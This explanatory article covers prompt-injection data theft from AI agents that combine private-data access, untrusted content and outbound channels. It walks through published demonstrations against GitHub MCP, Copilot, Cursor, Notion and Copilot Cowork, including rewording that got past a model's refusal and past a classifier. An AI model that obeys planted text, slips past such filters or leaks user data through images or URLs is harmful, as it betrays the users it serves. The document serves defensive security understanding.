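# Dangerous combinations of tools held by one AI agent

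## What are an agent's tools, and how are its calls approved?

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task for a user. A tool is ordinary software outside the model, such as a function that opens a file or sends an email, and a tool call is one request by the agent to run a tool with particular arguments. Agents now work inside people's mailboxes, document stores and browsers. Most of their tools are ordinary, but some combinations of ordinary tools are dangerous. If an agent can read private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out, anyone who can get a few sentences in front of it could steal that data. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

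### The agent loop

An office assistant might have six tools: read file, search mailbox, fetch web page, edit document, create calendar entry and send message. Its user might ask it to find the latest quote from a printing supplier, check it against the prices on the supplier's website and note the difference in the budget document.

The software around the model passes it this request, together with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of each tool. The model can only produce output, so to search the mailbox it writes a tool call, a structured request that names the search tool and gives the supplier's name as its argument. The software runs the search and appends the results to the text the model works from. The model then runs again and requests the supplier's price page, which the software also fetches and appends. A third tool call edits the budget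 document. When the model replies in plain text with no tool call, the loop ends and the user sees the answer.

*How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for Anthropic's agent-building toolkit, describes the same cycle in five steps and calls each round trip a turn. Its example, fixing a program's failing tests, takes three turns with tool calls and a fourth with only text. A harder task can chain dozens of calls, and the toolkit doesn't limit the number of turns unless the developer sets a maximum.

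A model's context window is the text it works from. It includes the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation, and the inputs and outputs of every tool. A session is one continuous run of an agent, during which earlier text stays in the window from one turn to the next. By the time the office assistant edits the budget, its window contains the user's request, some private emails and a page written by someone outside the company, and any of these can influence the edit. The agent needs earlier text for tasks such as comparing a quote with a price it read before, but a sentence it read in its second turn can also affect a call in its twentieth.

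A stranger's text can continue to influence an agent after a break. When a user resumes a session, Anthropic's toolkit restores the full context, including the files the agent read and the actions it took. When the context window is nearly full, the software replaces the older part with a summary. The summary may omit details but can still include what the stranger wrote.

### Tools from several servers

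An agent's tools need not come from the company that built the agent. Many arrive through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). *Parasites in the Toolchain*, a security study of MCP by Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025), describes a host, which is the application the user talks to, and servers, which are separate programs that supply the tools. One server might supply tools for files and another for email, and the host keeps a connection to each.

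When the host connects to a server, it asks for a list of that server's tools. Under the Model Context Protocol's current specification for tools, *Tools* (2026), each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema of the arguments the tool accepts. The model can then choose from the combined list by itself, based on the user's request and whatever else is in its context. The list may change over time, so the agent may later hold a different set of tools from the one the user agreed to.

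The standard is meant to let users mix tools, and its maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that users "routinely combine tools from several servers in one session". In Claude, these servers are called connectors, and Anthropic's guide explains how a user can add any server by its web address, including services the company has not verified. Zhao and colleagues treat a host with web search, local file access and email enabled as a common configuration, so the six-tool office assistant is a fairly ordinary product.

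An MCP server does not receive the calls an agent makes to other servers. MCP has no session of its own, and a server cannot relate one call to the next unless the agent passes an identifier with the call. For example, a mail server may receive a search request just after the agent has fetched a stranger's web page from a different server, and the protocol gives the mail server no record of that fetch. Only the host has the full history, so any rule that depends on the history has to run there.

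### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in content an agent reads, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a simple example. A recruiter's system asks a model whether a CV meets a job's requirements, and the candidate has put hidden text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate never accesses the recruiter's system directly. An agent can do more harm, because the model's output may be a tool call. David C says the worst case is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

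Jailbreaking is easy to confuse with prompt injection, but they are different problems (Willison, 2024). In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to break the rules its maker trained into it, for instance to get a recipe for napalm, whereas in a prompt injection on an agent, the user is the victim. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss injection as an embarrassment for the model's vendor, even though it puts their own users' data at risk.

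A language model cannot simply ignore instructions from the wrong source, because it has no guaranteed way to separate commands from data. In a database, by contrast, a programmer can use a parameterised query to guarantee that the engine never interprets form input as a command. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the text so far. Developers label the parts of that text as coming from the system prompt, the user or a tool, and they train models to treat tool results as information without authority, but the labels sit in the same sequence as everything else. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 78 papers, attributes the vulnerability to trusted prompts and untrusted tool results sharing one context, with no isolation of privilege between them.

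Researchers can measure how the labels affect a model's internal activity. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify each passage's label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the probe to a normal conversation, it assigned the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was still 83% after they removed all the labels, so the style of the text produced nearly the same internal signal as the label did. When style and label conflicted, the signal followed the style. These percentages come from one short conversation with one small open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others.

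The effect also tracked what agents did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate climbed from 2% where the probe showed the least confusion about who was speaking to 70% where it showed the most. (The paper uses "prompt injection" more broadly than Willison does, and includes jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted source.)

Models still don't obey every instruction they come across. In another test by Ye and colleagues, an agent summarising a web page followed a plain fake command from "the user" in at most 2% of runs with every model but one, which followed it in 26%. They argue that current defences are brittle against unfamiliar phrasings because they depend on recognising familiar attacks. David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries fixed SQL injection, and advises developers to focus on non-AI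 safeguards that limit what the system can do.

### Approval by consequence tier

Approval rules are a safeguard on an agent's tool calls. They usually assign each call a consequence tier, based on how much harm the call could do, and the tier determines whether a person has to approve it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the program rather than the model enforces the permission rules, so an instruction in the context window may change what the agent attempts without changing what the program allows.

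Companies use much the same criteria. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* tells developers to rate each tool's risk as low, medium or high, based on whether it only reads or also writes, whether its effects are reversible, what account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. A high rating can make the agent pause for a further check or hand the decision to a human. The guide's examples of actions that need human oversight are cancelling a customer's order, authorising a large refund and making a payment.

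According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code can read and search files without approval but needs it to run shell commands or change files. Users can add their own rules to allow a call, ask about it or deny it. The program checks deny rules first and allow rules last, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. When a call needs approval, the user sees the command with a short description and can agree once, agree to all commands of that form, or refuse. In the current version of the page, a saved rule for a shell command also covers future sessions in the same project, whereas approval for file edits lapses when the session ends. In "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

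Office assistants have similar approval settings under different names. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four: "always ask", "allow read actions", "allow low-risk actions" and "allow all actions". Actions that may need additional review include sending an email or an invitation, creating, editing or deleting a file, changing who has access to something, and buying things. Anthropic sorts the tools in Claude's connectors into types such as read-only and write/delete, and an organisation's administrator can set each type or each tool to "always allow", "needs approval" or "blocked". One suggested configuration lets Claude search and summarise email but not send it.

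The products differ in some details. Claude Code can ask for approval before it fetches a web page, even though a fetch changes nothing, and then save the answer for that domain. On Anthropic's developer platform, the platform's own tools run without approval by default, while tools from MCP servers require it. MCP servers can also attach hints that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, which the host can use if it trusts the server. Even so, the pattern is regular enough to classify the office assistant's six tools.

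| Tool | What a call does | Usual tier |
|---|---|---|
| Read file | Returns the text of a file in the user's storage | Runs automatically |
| Search mailbox | Returns messages that match a query | Runs automatically |
| Fetch web page | Returns the text of a page on the internet | Runs automatically, in some products after one approval per site |
| Edit document | Changes an existing file | Needs a prompt, sometimes only once per session |
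| Create calendar entry | Adds an event and may invite other people | Needs a prompt |
| Send message | Delivers text to a recipient, with no reliable way to take it back | Needs a prompt every time, or blocked |

None of the six tools deletes anything. A delete tool would belong in the same tier as sending a message, where the product requires approval for every call or blocks it.

This arrangement is sensible for preventing accidents, because the prompts fall mostly on calls such as deletions, where a mistake may be permanent, rather than on file reads, where a mistake does no harm. Sparing the user the other prompts also has some value, since developers of autonomous agents already treat confirmations as friction, according to the Model Context Protocol blog. Under the protocol's specification, there should always be a human able to deny a tool call. But "should" in a technical standard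 marks a recommendation, and each application may design the interaction as it likes.

All these schemes, at least in their basic form, are based on the assumption that the risk of a call is visible in the tool's name, its arguments and its direct effect. This is nearly true of deletions, since deleting the budget document does the same damage whatever the agent read beforehand. But a mailbox search can't be classed as safe or dangerous without knowing what other tools the agent has, as the maintainers point out on the Model Context Protocol blog. The office assistant's search for "password reset" runs automatically whether the user asked for it or a sentence on the supplier's website did.

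## Why do three ordinary capabilities together allow data theft?

If a stranger's text triggers a mailbox search, the search does no harm as long as the results stay in the agent's context window. To steal them, the stranger needs a way to get the request to the agent and a way to get the results out. Willison argued in June 2025 that many agents provide both. An agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally gives an attacker everything the theft requires, and users can easily assemble this combination by adding one useful tool after another. Two months earlier, *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (2025) had called the mixture a "toxic combination" that MCP tools easily create.

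### The three capabilities

An agent has access to private data when it can read something the attacker cannot. Mailboxes and file stores are the obvious sources, but an agent can see some private data without using a tool. Willison (2026) counts the memories that Claude keeps of a user's past conversations as private data, and the current conversation may also contain things the user wouldn't tell a stranger. Private data also includes credentials, such as API keys, which are the passwords programs use to log in to other services. Zhao and colleagues describe an attack that targets a settings file containing these keys.

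Exposure to untrusted content means that the agent takes in text or images that someone other than the user or operator could have written or altered, such as web pages. Anyone who knows an email address can write to it, so a tool that reads email provides both private data and untrusted content. So does a tool that reads a shared folder, if outsiders can add files to it. Even a tool's description can be untrusted content, because the host puts it in the context window and users don't normally see it. Willison adapts an example from the security company Invariant Labs, in which a tool for adding two numbers has a description that tells the model to read a private file and pass its contents to the tool as an extra argument.

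External communication is the hardest of the three to recognise. It includes sending an email, but also opening a web page, which most people would call reading. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a page sends the website the full address requested, and that websites commonly log these addresses. An address can include extra text after the site's name, so if an agent adds a client's name to the address of a page on an attacker's site and opens it, the attacker can read the name in the log.

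An agent can sometimes leak data without calling a tool. If its reply refers to an image on an outside server, the chat window requests the image to display it, and whatever the model wrote into the image's address goes to that server. An ordinary link would require the user to click, but PromptArmor, a security company, points out that chat apps such as Slack and Telegram fetch link previews automatically, so the data can leave as soon as the agent replies. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, adds that data can leak through database entries and support ticket replies that the attacker can read later. An email to the user's own inbox can also leak data if it contains images that load from an outside server when the user opens it.

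The office assistant's six tools look rather different when sorted by capability instead of by consequence tier.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | External communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read file | Yes | If outsiders can add or edit files | No |
| Search mailbox | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fetch web page | Not from public pages | Yes | Yes, through the address |
| Edit document | No | No | If an outsider can open the document |
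| Create calendar entry | No | No | If the entry invites an outsider |
| Send message | No | No | Yes |

Mailbox search and web fetch together provide all three capabilities, and both usually run without approval. Anthropic's developer documentation *Web fetch tool* warns that the tool poses a risk of exfiltration wherever Claude handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

### The theft in three steps

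Zhao and colleagues divide the attack into ingestion, collection and disclosure. Their attacker needs somewhere to put text that the agent will later read, and an email account or web server to receive the stolen data. The attacker does not have to break into the host, the model or any MCP server, or know which files or tools the victim has.

Suppose someone has broken into the printing supplier's website and added a paragraph to the price page in type too small for a human visitor to notice. The user then asks the office assistant for the same price comparison as before.

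**Ingestion.** The agent searches the mailbox for the quote and fetches the price page. The user wanted both calls, and both run automatically (if the product asks for approval once per site, the user has already approved this one). The page's text enters the context window, including the added paragraph, which contains instructions to look up emails about password resets and then open another page on the same site with the results written into the URL.

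**Collection.** If the model follows the instructions, it calls the mailbox search again with a new query. The tool works as its developer intended, and because the call only reads messages, its tier lets it run automatically.

**Disclosure.** The agent fetches a second page from the supplier's site, using an address that contains a password-reset link from the user's email. This call is also automatic, and the user has approved the site. The page doesn't have to exist, because the attacker only needs to read the address in the server's log.

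To finish the job, the agent then asks for permission to edit the budget document. The user agrees, and the agent adds a correct note about the price difference. The request to edit is the only permission request in the session after the user approved the site, and it is for a harmless change that the user asked for.

Anthropic lets its web fetch tool open only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, for example in a user's message or in search results, and not addresses that Claude has composed. That rule would block the disclosure step as described here, although Anthropic says some risk remains.

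The example in Zhao and colleagues uses email as the exit. A user asks for recent social media posts about a conference, and one of the posts contains instructions, presented as a routine diagnostic, to read the settings file and email its contents to an outside address. Under the usual tiers, sending the email would need approval, and an attentive user might refuse. The attack runs without human involvement only if the host executes every call automatically. Requiring approval to send messages therefore helps, but it guards only one of the exits in the table.

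### What happens without one of the capabilities

In *My Lethal Trifecta talk at the Bay Area AI Security Meetup* (2025), Willison says that removing any one of the three capabilities prevents the attack. The office assistant example shows why, and how much would have to be removed in each case.

If the assistant has no access to untrusted content, nobody outside can give it instructions, though it can still read private files and send messages. The assistant must lose access to incoming email as well as the web, since an attacker could send the same instructions in a message.

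If the assistant has no access to private data, the attacker cannot use it to collect any. The assistant may still fetch the altered page and try to follow the instructions, but it has no mailbox or files to search. It can still send a request to the attacker's server, but the request will contain nothing of value. This holds only if the conversation itself, including anything the assistant remembers from earlier ones, also contains no secrets.

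If the agent has no means of external communication, the first two steps still succeed, but it can't disclose the data to an outsider. The password-reset emails reach the context window, where only the user can see what the agent does with them. To cut off external communication, the developer would have to remove the send tool and also close off web addresses, images and links in replies, calendar invitations, and documents that outsiders can open.

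Willison limits the claim to theft. An agent that reads hostile text and can delete files might do serious damage without leaking anything, and an office assistant with every exit closed could still put a false figure in the budget. (Meta's Rule of Two, a design rule that allows an unsupervised agent at most two of three risky properties, builds on a similar idea.)

### The confused deputy

Ordinary access control doesn't stop the theft, because every request comes from a program that is entitled to make it. The mail server lets the assistant search the mailbox because the assistant has the user's permission. The attacker doesn't have that permission but benefits from the assistant having it.

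Security researchers call this situation a confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so the company had given it permission to write files in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

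According to Hardy, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and the company, and could not specify which one to use for a particular write. The remedy was to combine a file's name with the right to write to it in a single reference, which the compiler receives from whoever wants the output. A user who has no right to write to the billing file has no such reference to pass on.

An agent with a mailbox is a deputy in much the same position. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of systems with several agents, summarises the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." But *Silent Egress* (2026) identifies a difference from the traditional cases, where it is unclear whom the deputy is serving. With an agent, the uncertainty is whether the user intended it only to open a page or also to act on its contents.

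*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that an agent's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance, and that its authority may pass through a chain of people and programs. In its example, a user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The agent hands this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and makes the payment. It can check who is calling, but it cannot detect that a sentence in an email prompted the call.

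Tymshare could fix its compiler, but David C doubts that prompt injection will ever be completely fixed and calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. David C recommends, among other approaches, reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Once the office assistant had read the supplier's website, it would have no more access to the user's mailbox than the supplier has.

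Some researchers use "confused deputy" more narrowly, which can cause misunderstanding about remedies. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for an agent that has wider permissions than its user. For example, an employee without access to the HR database asks for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, supplies the list. A company can prevent this by making the agent act with the employee's permissions. That would not have protected the user of the office assistant, because the assistant already had only the user's permissions.

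### Why the highest tier does not bound the risk

Let P stand for access to private data, U for exposure to untrusted content and E for external communication. For a set of tools T, let C(T) be the set of these capabilities that at least one tool in T has. Theft of the kind Willison describes is possible when C(T) = {P, U, E}, and removing any of the three makes it impossible.

Approval by consequence tier gives each tool t a level r(t), such as 0 for "runs automatically", 1 for "needs a prompt" and 2 for "blocked". A developer who reviews the tools one by one may assume that the risk of the whole set is at most the maximum of r(t), the level of its most dangerous tool.

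The office assistant's mailbox search has c(t) = {P, U}, and its web fetch has c(t) = {U, E}. Both tools have level 0, so the maximum is 0, but their union is {P, U, E}. An agent with twenty tools that read different kinds of files on the user's own computer also has a maximum of 0, but its union contains no E, so it can't send anything out. Only the office assistant can leak data, but a rule based on the highest level alone can't distinguish the two agents. Adding up the levels doesn't help either, since both totals are 0.

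### Spera's theorem

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves a general version of this point. Its model has a set V of capabilities and a list of rules. Each rule (S, T) means that a system with every capability in the set S also gains every capability in the set T. Mathematicians call this structure a directed hypergraph. In an ordinary directed graph, each arrow goes from one point to another, but in a directed hypergraph an arrow can start from several points together.

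The closure of a set A, written cl(A), is every capability a system can reach from those in A. To compute it, one applies every rule whose conditions A meets, adds the results, and repeats until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing from a forbidden set of capabilities, F. The theorem is that two sets can each be safe while their union is unsafe.

The proof is a small example. Let V = {u₁, u₂, f}, let f be forbidden, and let the only rule be that u₁ and u₂ together give f. A system with only u₁ can't apply the rule, so cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, which is safe. The same is true of u₂, but a system with both reaches f. Spera shows that any such example needs at least three capabilities.

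The three capabilities in this example do not correspond to P, U and E, because they are two ingredients and a forbidden result. To represent data theft, the model needs a fourth element for the theft and a rule that P, U and E together produce it. Under that rule, mailbox search is safe alone because it provides only P and U, and web fetch is safe alone because it provides only U and E. An agent with both tools has all three, so it can produce the theft.

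An ordinary graph cannot represent a danger that requires three capabilities together. An arrow from u to v means that having u is enough to get v, so anything a combined system can reach lies on a path from a single capability that one of its parts already had. If both parts are safe, the graph will therefore always show the combination as safe. Drawing an arrow from P to data theft would classify every program that reads email as unsafe, while drawing no arrow would classify every tool set as safe. Spera acknowledges that adding a point for "P and U and E together" would solve the problem, but no component has that combination as a capability of its own.

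Testing tools two at a time is another shortcut, but it misses some dangerous combinations. It would catch Spera's example and the pairing of mailbox search with web fetch. But if three tools each have a different one of the three capabilities, every pair passes the test even though the full set allows data theft.

The theorem is a minor mathematical result, and Spera says the underlying observation is not new. Logicians knew it from systems of if-then rules, and security researchers have studied combinations of harmless privileges for decades. The paper's contribution is to apply the observation to AI agents. A developer who has checked every component separately has no guarantee that they are safe together.

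### A safe whole has safe parts

Spera also shows that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, because a system with fewer capabilities cannot apply any additional rules. A developer can therefore remove a tool from a safe agent without checking it again, but adding one requires a new check.

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) reach the same one-way conclusion about agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users download to extend an agent. They define a skill's capability space as all the ordered sequences its capabilities can form, using each capability at most once. When an agent combines two skills, the new space includes every sequence that either skill had before, so if the combination is safe, each skill must be safe too. But two safe skills can be unsafe together, because combining them also creates sequences that neither could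 produce alone.

One case involves two skills. The first loads a program's settings, including its passwords and keys, from a local file, and the second sends any data it receives to a web address. Each skill alone allows one sequence of actions, but together they allow four: "load", "send", "load then send" and "send then load". Loading the keys and then sending them is theft, but a reviewer who examines the skills one at a time never sees that sequence.

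By the same count, three tools that provide P, U and E separately have three sequences when kept apart and fifteen when combined. Data theft requires all three capabilities with E last, which leaves two sequences. In one, the agent reads the hostile text first and then looks for private data, as in the collection step above. In the other, the private data is already in the context window when the hostile text arrives. The office assistant reads the supplier's quote before it opens the website, so an attacker who wanted only the quote could skip the collection step.

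These proofs show what is possible but not how likely it is. In Spera's model, a rule always takes effect once its conditions hold, whereas a language model may ignore the hidden text. Spera leaves rules that only sometimes take effect to future research. Spera also reports that 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks had a step requiring several capabilities at once. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure does not measure how often combining capabilities causes harm.

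The proofs also hold only if the list of capabilities and rules is complete. A developer who doesn't realise that a web request can carry data out will leave E off the list for web fetch, and the calculation will then classify an unsafe tool set as safe.

Zhou and colleagues found that having the capabilities an attack needed was often not enough. They chose pairs of skills that together had those capabilities for a particular attack. Even with a prompt that helped connect the two skills, unmodified pairs caused the harm in only 27.9% of trials with one model and 9.7% with another. Their attacker also chose the skills and wrote the agent's task, which someone who hides text on a web page cannot do.

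Most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested rarely obeyed the simplest attacks. This makes Willison's view in June 2025 look too pessimistic for such attacks. He thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a plain request on a web page to email out private data. An attacker can still rephrase a failed request and try again, so Willison considers even a defence that stops 99% of attacks a failure.

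## What happened in products that combined all three?

Security researchers have repeatedly shown that the attack works on real products. The five cases below, from May 2025 to May 2026, are all demonstrations, and neither the researchers nor the vendors reported a real victim.

| Product | How the attacker's text got in | What the agent could read | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub MCP server (May 2025) | A public bug report | The user's private code | A public proposal to change some code |
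| Microsoft 365 Copilot, "EchoLeak" (June 2025) | An email | Emails, files and chats | An image in Copilot's answer |
| Cursor with Jira (August 2025) | A support ticket | Code and other files on a developer's computer | A web request or a comment on the ticket |
| Notion 3.0 (September 2025) | A PDF | A company's workspace, including its client list | A web search |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork (May 2026) | A skill file from the internet | The user's files in Microsoft 365 | An image in a message to the user |

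### One server with all three capabilities

GitHub is a website where programmers keep code in public or private repositories. Its official MCP server lets an agent read a user's repositories and the bug reports people file on them (issues), and propose changes to the code (pull requests). Anyone can file an issue or read a pull request on a public repository.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack that used only the GitHub MCP server. The researchers set up an account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal information. They filed an issue on the game that contained instructions for an agent. Then, acting as the account's owner, they asked Claude Opus 4 to look at the game's open issues. The agent read the hostile issue, went through the private repositories and opened a public pull request that named private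 projects and disclosed the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

Willison, in a post also titled *GitHub MCP Exploited*, wrote that the server has all three parts of the lethal trifecta. A user who installs only this server already has the dangerous combination, so a rule against mixing servers would not have helped.

The user could have stopped this attack by refusing approval. The researchers ran Claude in Anthropic's desktop app, which asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. But Invariant Labs says many users switch to "always allow" and stop watching what the agent does. The model's safety training didn't prevent the leak either, even though the researchers describe their injected instructions as fairly simple.

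GitHub had no faulty code to repair, because each tool did what its developers intended. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub alone could not solve the problem by changing its server, and advised users to limit an agent to one repository per session. That limit would have kept the private repositories out of a session that began with the public game. In August 2025, GitHub (2025) started scanning the server's tool calls for credentials whenever a public repository is involved. The scan may stop an agent from publishing an API key, but it would probably not have stopped the leak in the demonstration, because a salary or a plan to emigrate doesn't look like a credential.

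### Separate products that combine into a trifecta

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, and Jira is software that companies use to track work as tickets. Developers connect the two through MCP so that the agent can read and respond to tickets. Many companies' customer support systems automatically copy messages into Jira. A stranger who emails the support address can then create a ticket that a developer's agent will read.

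Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes two attacks that start with such a ticket. The first targeted credentials in the developer's code. Cursor refused a request for API keys in a ticket, noting that it should not search for sensitive data. The researcher then replaced "API keys" with the name of a fruit, and Cursor found a login token. An agent in this position can send the token out in a web address or post it as a comment on the ticket. If the company's support system copies comments to the customer, the attacker receives the token.

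The second attack targeted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, which developers often keep on their computers outside the project. The researcher used dummy credentials for the test and found that Cursor's External-File Protection setting did not stop the agent from reading files outside the project. Cursor refused several versions of the request before one worked. It then prepared a web request with the credentials in the address.

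That request waited for a person's approval because the researcher had turned off auto-run, the mode in which Cursor acts without asking. With auto-run on, the credentials would have left the computer immediately. Zenity Labs calls auto-run a common configuration, since approving every call is exhausting.

Cursor and Jira were dangerous in combination even without a bug in either product. Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) traces the untrusted content to Jira and the other two capabilities, reading local files and making web requests, to Cursor's built-in tools. A security team that listed only the MCP servers a developer had installed would have found Jira but missed the built-in tools. Snyk's own scanner didn't cover those tools until August 2025.

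Zenity Labs reported the problem on 27 June 2025, and three days later Cursor's team replied that it was a known issue. They advised users to review each server before installing it, to connect only servers that access trusted content, and to list sensitive files that the agent should not read. Zenity Labs also recommends such a list, but as a best effort rather than a guarantee.

The advice about trusted content is hard to follow because Jira is usually a company's own system, and a developer may not know that it contains outsiders' emails. Google took a similar position on Antigravity, its programming tool. According to Willison, Google's page for bug reporters in November 2025 listed data theft by prompt injection through the tool's browser agent as a known issue that Google was working to fix.

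### Exits that needed no approval

In the GitHub and Cursor attacks, a user who read the approval prompts could have refused the last step. In the other three attacks, the user had no chance to refuse, because the data left through an action that the product did not treat as sending anything.

#### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant material from their mailboxes, documents, internal websites and Teams chats. Researchers at Aim Labs, then part of Aim Security, found that anyone could steal some of this material by sending an employee an email. Ravia (2025) explains how in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

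The email had no effect until the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote a long email with sections on many office topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each one. After retrieving the email, Copilot put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image and included the image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the information to the attacker when it loaded the image.

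Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that Copilot couldn't send emails on its own. A reviewer of its powers might therefore have concluded that it couldn't communicate externally. The employee also had no tool call to approve at the moment of the leak, because Copilot only answered a question.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect prompt injections in incoming text, but Aim Labs got past it by wording the instructions as if they were meant for the human recipient. The attack also evaded Microsoft's limits on outside links and images. According to Ravia, customers' administrators had no setting that could have prevented the theft.

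Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and the public learned of it on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft's changes included stripping some kinds of links and embedded images from content that came in from outside. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts, though Copilot then ignores some relevant information.

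SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw received a critical severity score of 9.3, but that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that the product was in use. They also found no evidence of an attack outside Aim Labs' research.

#### Notion 3.0

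Notion is a workspace where companies keep documents and databases. Version 3.0, released in September 2025, added agents that can work through tasks on their own. Abi Raghuram of CodeIntegrity found a way to make them leak data, and Willison wrote about it within a day of the release.

The attack hid white text on a white background in a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report. When a user asked the agent to summarise the report, the agent followed the hidden text. It read the company's client list, put the clients' names and revenue figures into a web address, and gave the address to its search tool. The tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms, so it sent the client data to the attacker's server without any further action by the user.

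Like the office assistant's web fetch, this search tool could send data out, and approval by consequence tier would probably let it run automatically. Willison suggested that Notion could prevent such leaks through the tool by making it accept only search terms.

The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) describes a broader set of changes at Notion. The company improved its detection of hidden instructions, including those in attached files. It also began asking for the user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious or model-written link, and it let administrators turn off web access. Notion now also offers controls over which addresses agents can reach, and warns users that smaller models may be easier to manipulate. It acknowledges on its help page that no system protects perfectly against every attack.

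An approval prompt also has to come before the action. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* reports a later flaw in which Notion saved the AI's edits to a document before the user approved them. An attacker could use those edits to get data out even if the user then refused them. Notion fixed this in January 2026.

#### Copilot Cowork

Copilot Cowork is a Microsoft agent that carries out office tasks with its user's permissions. According to Microsoft's documentation, it asks before taking sensitive actions, such as sending an email or posting a message in Teams. But PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that Cowork sends messages to its own user without asking, and that the user can't change this.

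The exception makes sense if the only concern is who receives the message, because users are already entitled to read their own files. But images in the message can still leak data to an outside server when the user opens the message.

In the demonstration, the user had uploaded a skill file from the internet. Five of its 81 lines contained the attack. When the user asked for a summary of the week's work, the agent used the skill and followed those lines. It collected download links for the user's recent files, which included financial and personal data, and placed the links inside image addresses in a Teams message to the user. Opening the message sent the links to the attacker. The links were "pre-authenticated", so anyone who had one could download the file without logging in.

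Cowork's display of the completed task never showed the message's contents, even when the user clicked on the action. The attack worked in all five trials, a small number but enough to show that it wasn't a fluke. Claude Opus 4.7, a more capable model, leaked more documents than the product's automatic choice of model did, because it searched more thoroughly for the user's recent work.

PromptArmor treated the problem as a risk in the product's design and published it to warn users, but mentioned no fix from Microsoft. Administrators can block file downloads from SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage, so that the agent cannot obtain the links. But people can then view the affected files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. The risk is greater for a scheduled weekly summary, since nobody is there to notice anything odd while the agent works.

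### Have there been real thefts?

In September 2025, Willison told *The Economist* that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". That still seems true in early December 2026, although the evidence for it is weak. In August 2026, Willison was still predicting a major security disaster involving programming agents that year, and hoping to be wrong.

Two data breaches reported in September 2026 involved AI agents, but apparently as the attackers' tools. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that one person used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 credit-card records. *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator* (Townsend, 2026) describes a case in Spain where an agent allegedly logged in to a system, found a vulnerability and reached personal data. Neither breach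 seems to have involved a victim's own assistant reading hostile text and giving away its user's data.

Criminals are nevertheless trying prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents pay in cryptocurrency. Such an attack requires an agent that can spend money, but the agent doesn't need access to private data. By August, criminals were also developing tools for planting instructions in content that agents read, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

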